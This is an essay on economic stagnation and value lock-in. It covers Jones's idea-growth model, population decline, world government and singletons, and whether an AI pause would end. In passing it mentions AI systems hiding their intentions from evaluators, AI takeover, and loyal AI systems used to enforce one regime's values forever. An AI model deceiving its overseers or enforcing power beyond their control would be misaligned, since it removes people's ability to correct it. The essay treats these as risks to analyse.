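The exponent λ describes the return to adding researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. If it is lower, some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 3, the next 1% improvement takes eight times as much research each time knowledge doubles.

Knowledge grows at a steady rate only if N^λ grows as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of N must equal β times the growth rate of A. Long-run growth in knowledge is therefore λ/β times population growth. With λ = 1, β = 3 and a population growing by 1% a year, knowledge grows by about 0.33% a year. Jones assumes that income per person rises in proportion to knowledge, so income per person grows at that rate too.

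Growth has been faster than this because the number of researchers has risen much faster than the population. For knowledge to keep growing by 1% a year, the number of researchers would have to grow by 3% a year, doubling every 23 years. Countries have come closer to that rate by educating more people and employing a larger share of them in research. But the share can't rise above 100%, and once it stops rising, only population growth can add more researchers.

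The values come from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which compared research effort with results in a range of industries, products and firms. In all of them, effort was rising and progress per researcher was falling. The best-known example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping it going took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, or roughly 7% more every year for the same percentage gain. Jones takes β ≈ 3 from this research if λ is 1, or β ≈ 2 if λ is 3/4, so the ratio is close to a third in both cases.

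A note at Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of steady percentage growth as the benchmark. The latest doubling of a chip's density adds far more transistors than the first did, so an engineer today could be adding more than an engineer in 1971. This is a fair objection to the word "harder", but if a fixed number of researchers add the same amount to a total every year, the percentage gain still shrinks towards zero.

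The model is also awkward for accelerationists, because in it good policy makes a society richer but does not raise its long-run growth rate. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* finds the same in a 2026 version of the model, where saving and research effort mainly affect the level of income. If a government permanently halved the number of researchers, then with the values above, knowledge would end up about 21% lower than it would otherwise have been. That one-off loss would be huge, but knowledge would then keep growing at the same 0.33% a year.

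### When the population shrinks

Economic growth could stop if the population falls. Women need to have slightly more than two children each, on average, to keep a population constant. In the UN figures that Jones used, the average was 1.8 in the United States, 1.7 in China and 1.3 in Italy and Spain. China's population has been falling since 2022, and in 2024 the UN projected that the world's population would peak in the 2080s at about 10.3 billion.

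The table applies Jones's equation with λ = 1 and β = 3, starting from growth of 1% a year:

| Population change per year | Knowledge after 100 years (today = 1) | Yearly growth by then | Knowledge after 300 years | Yearly growth by then |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +1% | 1.83 | 0.44% | 3.88 | 0.34% |
| None | 1.59 | 0.25% | 2.15 | 0.10% |
| −1% | 1.43 | 0.13% | 1.57 | 0.01% |

A constant population learns ever more slowly but can eventually pass any level of knowledge, whereas a shrinking population's knowledge has a limit. If the population falls by 1% a year forever, all its future members together will do only as much research as today's population could do in 100 years. Knowledge therefore never rises above 1.59 times its present level, the amount a constant population would reach after a century.

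Jones uses the name "Empty Planet" for this outcome, in which living standards level off while the population dwindles towards zero. He finds that income would stop growing at 60% to 90% above today's level, depending on the value of λ. Even in older models where ideas never get harder to find, it would stop at about 2.7 times today's level. He assumes that knowledge is never lost. If it decayed at a steady rate, living standards would eventually fall.

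He then lets people choose how many children to have. Parents don't consider that their child might discover something useful to everyone else, so they have fewer children than would be best for society. A government could correct this by subsidising births. In his calibration, a government that does so in time gets both a growing population and lasting growth. But if it waits until TFP growth has fallen below about 0.1% a year, even the best policy leads to the Empty Planet. By then there is so much knowledge per person that another researcher would add almost nothing, so there is little reason to encourage extra births.

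This is the closest thing in growth economics to lock-in. The people in Jones's model could still have larger families, just as the ruler in the earlier example could still lift the religious decree, but they no longer have enough reason to. The best policy depends on how much the government values future people, though, and a longtermist government might value them enough to subsidise births anyway.

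The trap is also a long way off. The world's population hasn't started to fall, and if it began shrinking by 1% a year today, growth would take about 120 years to fall to 0.1%, using the values in the table. This estimate is rough because Jones found the threshold with a somewhat different calibration.

### The danger of stopping halfway

MacAskill devotes a chapter of *What We Owe the Future* to stagnation. As The Philosopher notes, he opens it with the Islamic Golden Age, a period of great scientific achievement that faded. He expects a slowdown for the reasons economists give, which Crooked Timber's *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* summarises as innovation getting harder and fertility falling as countries grow richer. It also criticises him for treating stagnation as inevitable. The economics doesn't show that stagnation is inevitable, and MacAskill himself discusses AGI as a way to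 avoid it.

Besides lost income, he worries that technology could stall at a dangerous level. He compares humanity to a climber on a cliff without ropes, who will eventually tire and fall if he stays where he is. A world stuck with the technology of the 1920s, for example, would have had to keep burning fossil fuels, with no prospect of solar panels or nuclear power. A future society might stall when it could engineer pandemics but could not yet defend itself against them.

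Even a small yearly risk becomes serious if it lasts long enough. If a stalled society has a 0.1% chance of catastrophe each year, its chance of avoiding one is about 90% over a century but about 37% over 1,000 years (0.999^1000).

The result depends heavily on the risk staying constant. A society that stopped inventing could still lower the risk by building better hospitals, guarding its laboratories more carefully and signing treaties. If it halved the yearly risk at the end of every century, its total chance of catastrophe would be only about 18%, however long it lasted.

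Progress also has risks. If reaching safer technology took 100 years with a 1% risk each year, the chance of catastrophe would also be about 63%, and progress would be no safer than standing still for 1,000 years. The argument therefore favours progress only if the dangerous period is short enough, or safe enough, to offset the danger from new inventions. The economic model in Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020) suggests it might be, because richer people are willing to spend more on safety. Many longtermists would rather change the order of inventions, so that vaccines and detectors arrive before the weapons they protect against.

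MacAskill thus shares the accelerationists' dislike of a plateau, but his argument doesn't imply that every technology should advance as fast as possible. It also gives him reason to fear even temporary stagnation, since 1,000 years of it would be enough.

### If AI does the research

Jones's ceiling exists because only people find ideas. If AI systems can do research, N includes them too, and their number depends on computers instead of births. Carollo and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms make AI models three times more efficient each year. If AI could do every part of research, the same computers could run three times as many AI researchers each year as the year before. With λ = 1 and β = 3, knowledge would grow by about 44% a year, whereas American TFP grew by 0.8% in 2025.

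Part of that gap is a matter of time. Carollo and colleagues find that most firms still use AI little or not at all, and the Minneapolis Fed's *How is AI influencing interest rates?* (2026) notes that gains from technological revolutions meet obstacles and arrive slowly. But the calculation also treats cheaper AI as more capable AI, even though running more copies won't complete a task that no existing AI can do. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models lower cost and greater capability separately.

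AI is already doing some research that used to require exceptional people. Carollo and colleagues mention that it has resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, and that it is used to study proteins and speed up AI research itself. Mathematics suits AI particularly well because it doesn't require a laboratory, but most inventions need physical tests, which could hold back everything else.

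Suppose a drug project takes 12 months: nine for reading, planning and analysis, and three for waiting while cells grow. An AI that did all the thinking instantly would make the project four times faster, but no further improvement in its thinking would help. Economists call steps like the wait for cells bottlenecks or "weak links". *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) reviews several models in which weak links keep growth from exploding, including one by Jones and Christopher Tonetti. It contrasts these with a 2026 model by Tom Davidson and colleagues, in which growth can still explode if AI takes over the remaining tasks quickly enough.

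This dispute is mostly about how much growth will speed up, and even the cautious side doesn't predict a halt. The risk of stagnation depends more on whether some essential part of research will always need people. If it does and the population keeps shrinking, knowledge will still stop growing, but at a higher level. With the fourfold speed-up from the drug example and a population falling by 1% a year, it would stop at about 2.35 times its present level, compared with 1.59 times without the speed-up. If AI and robots can do every part of research, this limit disappears, at least until there is little left to discover.

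Nobody has measured this well enough to say which will happen. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) includes in its list of remaining work an estimate of when acceleration would sustain itself once AI's effects on the wider economy are included. It also calls for surveys and field experiments inside leading AI companies. AI doesn't have to cause an explosion to prevent stagnation. If λ is 1 and β is 3, total research effort growing by 3% a year would keep knowledge growing by 1% a year, and AI could supply that growth in effort even if the number of human researchers slowly fell.

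### Ways out of a slow decline

Stagnation of this kind looks like a slow trend that people could reverse, and it would become permanent only if several separate ways of escaping it all failed. AI is the most promising one. Jones mentions two others. Medicine might greatly reduce death rates, or groups that have many children might come to make up most of the population. Fertility among ultra-Orthodox Jews in Israel has been above seven children per woman in recent decades. If a group that made up 1% of humanity grew by 3% a year while everyone else declined by 1%, it would be the majority in about 115 years. Its children might leave or choose smaller families, as the descendants of most large families have done, but the decline would be permanent only if this happened in every such group.

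Deliberate attempts to raise fertility have a worse record. South Korea has spent heavily to encourage births, yet its fertility rate fell to 0.72 in 2023, the lowest of any country, and has recovered only slightly since. No rich country has raised fertility from far below replacement to above it and kept it there. But governments have hardly begun to treat falling populations as a threat to science, and they have a century or more to try other methods.

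Technology can decline without a ban. Jones cites the economist Michael Kremer's observation that technology in Tasmania deteriorated over thousands of years, possibly because a small population forgot more than it discovered. Rising seas had cut the island off from Australia, and it stayed isolated until Europeans arrived. A world with a shrinking population would have no outsiders to restore lost knowledge, but it would start with billions of people, and with written records and computers to preserve what they knew.

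A worldwide ban on AI would slow progress but not stop it while the population is growing. Once the population is shrinking, a ban would rule out the most promising way to escape the decline, and Jones's ceiling would apply for as long as the ban lasted and fertility stayed low.

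## Why both fears centre on a single world authority

A worldwide ban on AI would last only as long as every country obeyed it, and a dictator's values could survive for a million years only if no foreign power interfered. Both camps therefore worry about a single world authority with no outside rivals. In the past, governments that went badly wrong usually had neighbours that were doing better, which made it harder for them to continue.

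### How rivals force change

*What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) describes how other states can limit or correct one state's failures. A state that stagnates or adopts a ruinous economic system may fall behind its competitors or suffer an invasion. Some of its people may leave. Inventions made elsewhere may eventually reach it, and the example of more successful societies may encourage reform or revolution.

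The threat of invasion can be enough. According to Jared Diamond's account, which *AGI and Lock-in* cites, the arrival of American warships in 1853 prompted Japan to lift its limits on shipbuilding and take up guns again, after almost completely abandoning them. Historians dispute how complete the disarmament was, because villagers kept many guns for hunting and for scaring animals away from crops. But Japan's rulers had let their weapons fall far behind Europe's while no neighbour threatened them, and they started to catch up before fighting the newcomers.

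Caplan describes a slower kind of pressure in "The Totalitarian Threat", his chapter in Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). Totalitarian governments limited contact with foreigners, but news that people elsewhere were richer and happier leaked in anyway. Senior officials were the most likely to see the outside world for themselves, and many lost faith in the system. Caplan thinks this is probably the main reason new leaders so often softened totalitarian policies. In his view, the Soviet Union collapsed largely because a reformer, Mikhail Gorbachev, became leader, and the Politburo could have prevented this by considering only hardliners for the post.

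A totalitarian government therefore faces a dilemma. If it stays open, its future leaders will see that other countries do better. If it shuts itself off, as North Korea and communist Albania did, it can no longer borrow ideas and its progress becomes very slow. Eventually it may fall so far behind that foreigners can remove it at little risk to themselves.

A totalitarian world government would escape this dilemma. Its officials would have no better society to compare with their own, and it could stagnate without falling behind a rival. Caplan adds that stagnation could make such a government more stable, because "avoid all change" is an easier rule to follow than "avoid any change that might weaken the regime". He connected the two fears 14 years before the first e/acc posts.

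The Soviet case is only one example, and historians also blame the collapse on falling oil prices, the war in Afghanistan and nationalism in the republics. Rivals make change more likely but don't guarantee it. North Korea's regime has now lasted longer than the Soviet Union did, even though South Korea next door is far richer, and its nuclear weapons make it dangerous to remove.

Removing rivals also doesn't require a single government. Caplan points to George Orwell's *1984*, in which three totalitarian superstates fight forever. None of them shows the others' officials a better way to live, and each only has to keep up with other stagnant societies. He thinks the main danger to such a system would be an increase in the number of countries, since one might liberalise and make the rest look bad.

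### A world with one decision-maker

Bostrom uses "singleton" to mean a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. That agency must be able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its territory, including taxation. A world government could be a singleton, but so could a superintelligent machine, or a moral code if enough people followed it and punished those who did not. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies were within reach.

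Bostrom thinks a singleton will probably form eventually. He thinks it could stop arms races and other contests that leave everyone worse off. But a bad singleton would not face the pressures that rescue a failing state, so if it went wrong, the whole civilisation would too. A good singleton could reduce this danger by deliberately keeping a variety of societies inside it.

In his essay for Forethought, MacAskill makes a similar argument about any global concentration of power. Even a well-meaning world government would lose a historically important source of pressure to change. He expects a dictatorship to be worse. A world dictator could in principle give up power or reflect carefully on moral questions, but nobody could make the dictator listen to opposing arguments. He also thinks the people most likely to become dictator are unusually likely to be sadistic or narcissistic.

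A new world government could extend its rule in stages, without permanent security from the start. MacAskill imagines leaders who are very likely to hold power for ten years and use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. If they had a 95% chance of surviving each stage, they would have about a 42% chance of surviving 17 stages, which add up to 1.3 million years. The argument depends on each stage being long enough to prepare for one twice as long, and no past government has managed anything like that. If every stage lasted only ten years, 17 of them would add up to 170 years.

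In *Liberalism Forever*, Goldstein and Salib (2026) object that longtermists spend too much time on what a dominant institution could do and too little on how one could arise. No institution in history has been dominant in the sense that *AGI and Lock-in* assumes. Elections, separate branches of government and individual rights exist partly to prevent any group from becoming dominant, so Goldstein and Salib doubt that people in liberal societies would agree to create a dominant institution. Crooked Timber similarly complains that MacAskill's book treats technology as the cause of lock-in and neglects the institutions that prevent empire and keep cultures diverse.

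The absence of a world state so far is weak evidence, though. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that the technology to run one has not existed for long. A world state could also arise without agreement. In his paper on singletons, Bostrom suggested that whoever made a breakthrough in AI could use it to stop everyone else from catching up. Caplan replied that modern communications would spread the breakthrough before the leader could use it to rearrange world politics. If AI capabilities explode, as MacAskill expects, a small lead could become decisive before rivals had time to copy the breakthrough. If progress is more gradual, Caplan's reply is much stronger.

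### Caplan's odds

Caplan gave a 5% chance that a totalitarian world government would emerge within 1,000 years and last at least 1,000 more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries did not fall, and at 25% if it fell to one.

He admits that these figures are guesses, and they don't quite agree with his text. If a single world state carries a 25% risk and the overall risk is 5%, he must put the chance of such a state at 20% or less. Yet he also writes that world government is likely to emerge gradually over a few centuries, which means that either the 5% is too low or the 25% is too high.

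The gap between 0.1% and 25% still gives a rough idea of how useful a world government would have to be. Someone who thought lasting totalitarianism was as bad as extinction would want the government to cut other existential risks by about 25 percentage points over the same period. Ord has estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next century at one in six. If that risk recurred every century and a world government halved it, the chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 years would fall by 26 points, from about 84% to 58%. The harms and benefits would then be almost equal, and small changes in the assumptions could make either one larger.

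### Thiel's Antichrist

Thiel presents his version of the fear in religious terms. He gave a series of lectures on the Antichrist in San Francisco in autumn 2025 and took them to Paris and Rome in early 2026. *Peter Thiel says Obama and Pope Leo are exploiting AI fears* (Tuddenham, 2026) reports that Thiel sees the Antichrist as a figure who halts technological progress and promotes a "one world government". In leaked recordings of the San Francisco lectures, he says he expects the Antichrist to be someone who wants to stop science, and he gives the climate activist Greta Thunberg and the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples of the type.

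Thiel's political argument, which doesn't depend on the theology, is that fear of a catastrophe leads people to demand protection, and if the danger could come from any country, only a world authority could provide it. That authority would have the power to stop technology everywhere, and nobody outside it could object. In a 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, he described a government that would log every keystroke to make sure nobody programmed a dangerous AI.

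Thiel gave his latest lectures privately in Nashville on 28 September and 5 October 2026, and Politico obtained recordings. He accused Barack Obama and Pope Leo XIV of using public anxiety about AI to make themselves popular. He also said that effective altruism had "brainwashed a significant portion of the people working on AI".

Obama urged Democrats to prepare a framework for a public conversation about AI policy, and the pope has asked companies to build ethical guardrails into their models. Neither of these recent proposals comes close to a world government. National governments have restricted reactors and drugs for decades without a world authority, so AI regulation doesn't by itself lead to one. Thiel's argument applies only to rules that would fail if a single country ignored them.

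In Rome, Catholic commentators and Italian politicians publicly disputed Thiel's ideas. Other critics have noted that his Antichrist closely resembles the people who want to regulate his own businesses. Thiel co-founded Palantir, which sells data analysis software to armies and police forces. In the same 2025 interview, Douthat suggested that an Antichrist who had stopped progress might be glad to use what Palantir had already built. Thiel replied only that he didn't think he was doing that. *Why Is Peter Thiel so Preoccupied With the Antichrist?* (Ventureyra, 2026), a partly sympathetic essay in a Catholic magazine, also notes Thiel's links to surveillance and military AI but says his questions deserve attention.

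This objection doesn't refute the argument, since someone can describe a danger accurately while contributing to it. But Thiel does leave out that a world authority would need tools of control, which lightly regulated private companies could develop as easily as a safety agency could.

The Antichrist is also an odd symbol for a permanent halt. In the Book of Revelation, the beast that Christians often identify with him rules for only 42 months. Thiel's listeners could believe the whole prophecy, but they would still need Caplan's argument about the absence of an outside world to conclude that progress would stop forever.

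### The vulnerable world

Some longtermists have given Thiel reason to worry. In 2019 Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. So far every ball has been white or grey, meaning good or mixed, but a black one would be a technology that destroys the civilisation that discovers it. His examples include a biological weapon with which one person could kill billions, and a nuclear bomb that anyone could make from simple materials.

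Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless governments become far better at preventing it. At present, they can't reliably stop individuals from acting in secret or make every other state cooperate. People's motives vary so widely that someone would probably use a weapon that anyone could make.

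Bostrom concluded that protection against some of these dangers would require extremely effective policing and strong global governance. As an example of what the policing might involve, he imagined a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones. AI would watch the recordings and pass anything suspicious to a human officer. He calculated that if this cost $140 per person per year, it would take less than 1% of the world's economic output. A single country that refused to take part, perhaps because its constitution protected privacy, could leave everyone exposed.

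He did not recommend building this system. He warned that a pernicious ideology might capture a world government and permanently block alternatives, and he left open whether the benefits outweigh such dangers. According to a comment on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, critics often miss how narrow his claim is. He calls mass surveillance necessary only if a sufficiently destructive technology exists, and the reason to prepare for it is only as strong as the hypothesis is probable.

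In Bostrom's account, a worldwide monitoring system would take years to build, and a new weapon might give much less warning. Waiting for proof of the danger could therefore leave too little time, but acting early would mean accepting a certain loss of freedom because of a danger that might not exist. In one of the worst scenarios in Caplan's chapter, exaggerated fears of doom are used to justify a world government, which then becomes totalitarian. He argues that moderation and inaction are underrated, though he accepts that a small chance of totalitarianism is better than certain destruction.

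However, the Panopticon differs from Thiel's Antichrist in its purpose. Bostrom wanted to identify the conditions under which science and technology could safely keep advancing. If the police could reliably stop anyone from misusing an invention, governments would have less reason to forbid research into it. A world authority might therefore allow more progress than nervous national governments would, but it would have to watch everyone.

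### The lock-in paradox and the long reflection

MacAskill faces a similar difficulty over values. In passages that Hanson quotes in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that complete freedom would not keep the future open, because without any rules, ideologies that are better at building armies and eliminating their competitors might take over. He concludes that people need to lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values, and he calls this the "lock-in paradox".

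MacAskill's suggestions include protecting certain forms of free speech and perhaps limiting how populous any country may become, much as competition law limits monopolies. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation*, a critical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that competition law usually allows a company to become a monopoly by fair means. A strict limit on a country's power might also force the United States to stop immigration. This would undermine MacAskill's proposal to let people move freely and treat their choices as evidence of which societies are better.

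The fixed rules would ideally protect a "long reflection". Ord and MacAskill imagine that once humanity has made existential risk very low, it could spend centuries or longer working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible, such as settling the stars. In one interview, MacAskill suggested this period might last a million years.

Hanson considers this a terrible idea. In *Long Reflection Is Crazy Bad Idea* (Hanson, 2021), he points out that small decisions routinely add up, within a few decades, to changes that are enormously expensive to reverse. Nobody planned the spread of cars, for example, but rebuilding cities to work without them would now be a vast project. An authority that prevented all such changes for centuries would have to intervene in ordinary life far more than one that only controlled nuclear weapons or pandemics. People would also get used to a static world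 and might come to see it as ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever.

Hanson extended the charge in his 2022 response to MacAskill's book. He argued that a central power strong enough to limit competition between nations could itself become the dominant power whose values never change. MacAskill wants such a power in order to prevent lock-in, but Hanson says MacAskill doesn't even consider this risk.

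Growth creates another problem. Goldstein and Salib calculate that an economy growing by 3% a year would be roughly 360 times larger after 200 years. They argue that a society could reflect before such a change only if it stopped even modest growth in the meantime. This overstates the conflict, because a society could become much richer without settling space or fixing anyone's values. MacAskill also imagined that the reflection would begin with far more powerful technology than people have now, so a halt would come relatively late. But the rules could still do harm. *The Long Reflection as the Great Stagnation* warns that when an economy stops growing, people can gain only at one another's expense, and they may use moral arguments to do so. Without practical problems to test their thinking, they might also reason worse about ethics.

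The best reply to Hanson is to propose much narrower restrictions. Ord, whom Hanson quotes at length, rejects a politically uniform world and prefers the "bare minimum of internationally binding constraints" needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. A commenter on *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* proposes forbidding only changes that nobody could reverse even in principle, and allowing those that are very hard to reverse. Hanson answers that if a change counts as reversible no matter how much effort reversing it would take, it isn't clear that anything except extinction is irreversible.

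His answer is right about most social change, but a few actions seem different. Nobody could recall a fleet of probes that had left for other galaxies at nearly the speed of light, and it might be impossible to dismantle an army of AI systems ordered to enforce one constitution forever. A rule against a short list of such actions would leave people free to change their cities, religions and economies. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest a compatible design, an institution that resists all change except through a few approved processes, such as democratic votes or moral reflection.

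Even a short list needs an enforcer, though. A body that could inspect every launch site and large data centre, and defeat any country that refused, would have much of the power that Hanson fears, while one too weak to trap the world might be unable to stop a single determined government. Limiting the authority to a short list would reduce the danger considerably, mainly because it would have less to do, but it might still exceed its limits. Enforcing a pause on AI would raise the same problem.

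Another option is to accept more external danger in order to keep rival powers. Caplan recommends this because competing governments have to treat people well enough that they don't leave, and because comparing different policies shows which ones work. Goldstein and Salib also prefer many powers, governed by markets and democracy, with only basic common rules at the widest level. This approach protects well against a bad singleton, but it depends on the technologies in Bostrom's urn being manageable without one.

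### Does control without rivals stop innovation?

Caplan's argument shows that a world government could survive stagnation, but not that its leaders would choose it. They might still want better medicine, more wealth or protection from asteroids. Bostrom warns against assuming that every singleton would be as rigid and unimaginative as a large bureaucracy. Some might encourage internal variety because it helped them achieve their goals.

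In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economists Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman tested part of this by asking whether political control and innovation in facial recognition supported each other in China. They compared 9,267 incidents of unrest between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database of news reports, with almost three million government procurement contracts from 2013 to 2019. After unrest in an area, local officials bought significantly more facial recognition technology and more high-resolution cameras.

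To test whether the purchases worked, the researchers used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest and which officials can't control. Weather that usually encouraged protest did so less in places that had already bought a lot of the technology. This evidence is indirect, because the places that bought more may have differed in other ways, though the result held when the researchers allowed for differences such as local wealth.

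The companies that won the contracts also produced about 49% more software products in the two years after winning one than before, including products for commercial customers, and became more likely to export. The researchers found no detectable harm to AI companies without contracts. Spending on control thus helped the state suppress unrest and its suppliers improve their technology, which made further control easier.

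These findings are strong evidence against the idea that autocracy always stifles technology. They are less informative about a world state, because China has rivals to keep up with, foreign ideas to borrow and foreign customers to sell to. Caplan expected ordinary authoritarian governments to do better with technology than totalitarian ones, because they can provide enough prosperity that they can let their people see the outside world. Facial recognition is unusually useful to a government that fears protest, so the result may not extend to inventions that help dissidents. If the technology ended unrest completely, officials would also lose one of their reasons to buy more of it.

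### Fixed values with moving technology, and the reverse

Values can last while technology changes a great deal. MacAskill mentions the liberal values in the US Constitution, which have survived in modified but recognisable form for more than two centuries. In that time Americans went from sailing ships to spacecraft. An AI-enforced constitution could preserve its values for far longer while technology kept advancing. In the past, new technologies have often favoured new values, as when the printing press helped to spread Protestantism. But *AGI and Lock-in* argues that once a coalition is dominant and has as many loyal AI systems as it wants, no invention is likely to help a powerless group enough to overthrow it.

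The Roman Empire is an example of the opposite. In 303 Emperor Diocletian began a severe persecution of Christians, and by 380 Christianity was the official religion. Farming, transport and weapons hardly changed over those decades. Similarly, the shrinking population in Jones's model could run out of new ideas while its politics and religion kept changing.

The second combination is much harder to sustain if a government causes it. A ban on technology lasts only while officials enforce it, and if their values could change, some later generation would probably want what the ban prevented and lift it. A permanent ban would therefore need at least one fixed value, opposition to the technology among those in power. To that extent, the stagnation that accelerationists fear from a world government is a special case of the value lock-in that longtermists fear. Stagnation from falling populations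 or from research getting harder doesn't depend on anyone's values staying fixed, and it could happen with hundreds of independent countries still competing.

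## Would a pause on AI ever end?

A pause on AI, a halt to or limit on developing more capable systems, brings the two fears into conflict. Its longtermist supporters want more time to prevent extinction, an AI takeover or a permanent dictatorship. Accelerationists expect the pause itself to do permanent damage, and some longtermists think it might. At a DealBook panel in November 2026, the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks called for a pause on training the most advanced models. Constantin (2026), in *DealBook AGI panel*, reports that the entrepreneur Max Hodak answered that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state".

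### Three routes to a pause without an end

Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, made the most detailed case for this worry in 2023. He estimated a 10% to 50% chance that society will restrict advanced AI by law, with no fixed, predictable end date, and that the restrictions will delay its spread by more than ten years compared with a world without them. A ban that lasted 30 years would count, so his range is not an estimate of the chance of a permanent pause.

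He saw three ways this could happen. Governments could ban advanced AI outright because they feared it, as many have banned human cloning. They could announce a short pause and keep extending it, as Germany did with its nuclear moratorium. Or they could regulate AI so strictly that building it stayed legal but became impractical, much as happened with new nuclear reactors in the United States.

Barnett thought a temporary pause would probably be extended by default. Many people worry that an AI system could hide its intentions even from someone examining it closely. If they are right, no available test can strictly prove that a new system is safe, and he doubted that companies could provide such proof within decades. Workers might also want to keep the pause to protect their jobs, and some people would want to keep it because they preferred the world as it was. The campaigners who had asked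 for six months would have no special power to end it.

He also warned that chips and algorithms may keep improving during a pause, and that companies could use all those improvements at once when it ended. AI capabilities might then jump almost overnight. The longer the pause, the larger the possible jump, so each extra year would give cautious politicians a better reason to wait another year. Governments could reduce this danger by also limiting chip production, or by lifting the restrictions in small steps.

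The argument about proof is convincing only if the law requires proof. The FDA approves drugs that it knows will harm some patients, because it weighs the harm against the benefits. A law on AI could likewise set an acceptable level of risk. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, who strongly favours being able to slow AI down, warns supporters of a pause against insisting on formal proof or near-total consensus before lifting it, since waiting has its own dangers. Carlsmith works at Anthropic but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.

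Some supporters say a pause should have no set length and should end when there is something close to a global consensus that either AI is safe or the risk is worth taking. If every major power had to agree, any one of them could keep the pause going forever.

### Could anyone hold a pause for decades?

A pause can't become permanent if people keep breaking it. Barnett compared enforcing a pause to closing tax havens, which have survived many attempts to close them because each one profits by refusing to cooperate. A country that built advanced AI while others waited could gain far more, and he suggested that it might become richer than the rest of the world combined within a decade.

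Breaking the pause would also become cheaper. If a worldwide ban on advanced chips made computing ten times as expensive, and the price then halved every two and a half years, it would return to its old level in a little over eight years. Barnett also cited an estimate that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given result in image recognition about every nine months. If both trends continued, the cost of training a model would return to its old level in less than two years.

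To stop this, governments would have to restrict research as well as chips, and much of that research is people thinking and sharing ideas. Barnett concluded that a pause of more than a few decades would plausibly require a global police state, though he called this uncertain. He also thought the damage could outlast the pause. People in the former East Germany still vote differently from people in the West decades after reunification, and a society used to constant surveillance might also keep some of its habits. He said he would still prefer a police state to a clearly imminent AI catastrophe, but he did not think the evidence for such a catastrophe was strong enough.

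Carlsmith reaches a similar view about very long pauses and a more hopeful one about short ones. He uses an estimate that algorithmic progress halves the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of a paused leader's computing power would catch up in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth in about four and a half. Progress would probably slow during a pause because researchers would have less computing power for experiments, although AI that does research could speed it up.

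The supply chain for advanced chips runs through very few companies, and large data centres are hard to hide. Carlsmith therefore guesses that a large coalition of countries could prevent dangerous AI for at least a few years, and perhaps much longer, mainly by controlling computing power. He thinks secret work on algorithms would be a serious obstacle to a pause lasting decades and might make one impossible. He would find the surveillance needed to rule out such work more frightening than the controls on chips.

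*Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia*, a 2023 essay, disputes that a long pause on AI would require a police state. It points to American nuclear power, geoengineering and several other technologies that have made little progress for decades under ordinary institutions. Holding them back did not require a world government, and the rest of the economy kept growing. The essay predicts that algorithmic progress would slow dramatically during a long pause, as money and talented people moved to other industries. Countries that ignore international rules also tend to be poor places for advanced research.

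Most of the essay's examples cover about 50 years, which the author considers useful evidence about a 100-year pause but much weaker evidence about a 1,000-year one. Over that long, each generation would have to persuade the next that the restrictions were worth keeping. The author doubts that a police state would do this better than ordinary regulators, because it too would collapse if its elite stopped believing in it.

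The nuclear comparison is less reassuring about AI than it looks, because a reactor is large and fixed in place, while anyone can copy a trained model in minutes. The essay acknowledges this difference and replies that most proposed rules apply to hardware, which is a good answer as long as dangerous AI needs a large data centre.

If the essay is right, a long pause would be much less oppressive than Barnett feared. But it would also be easier to sustain, because a dull set of licensing rules provokes less resistance than a police state. Accelerationists could therefore accept every example in the essay and become more worried about stagnation.

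### Who would restart development?

Hanson, who had already attacked the idea of a long reflection, criticised a pause in two posts in 2026. He wrote that societies have often blocked big changes and that outside forces later unblocked some of them. But he knew of no committee that had been given the power to block a change until it seemed good and had then allowed it. Such committees, he wrote, have "typically just blocked change indefinitely". He also argued that a global pause would require frighteningly large powers, and that people would learn little from it because most of what they know about AI comes from using it. He saw little reason to think that researchers were close to dramatic improvements in controlling AI.

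Hanson's claim is wrong about committees in general. Recombinant DNA and gain-of-function research were both paused, then allowed to resume once there were safety rules. The FDA makes similar decisions every month. His claim is more plausible if he means a single worldwide authority over a whole field of technology, but no such authority has existed, so there is no historical evidence of how one would behave.

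How much researchers could learn during a pause depends on what it covers. If it stopped only the training of more powerful models, they could still study existing ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers of later ones. He compares studying those models to experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. He thinks current models are a rich source of evidence about how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If he is right, researchers could use a pause now to gather some of the evidence needed to end it.

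Katja Grace, who co-founded the research group AI Impacts, thinks there is little risk that AI development would never restart after a pause. In *Live disagreements with people around me* (Grace, 2026), she compares people who worry about this to someone on fire who won't let anyone put out the flames for fear of never being warm again. She argues that people are unlikely to forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She also questions why the present generation should think itself so much more capable of acting than later ones. She thinks the stakes of regulating AI too much are tiny compared with those of regulating it too little.

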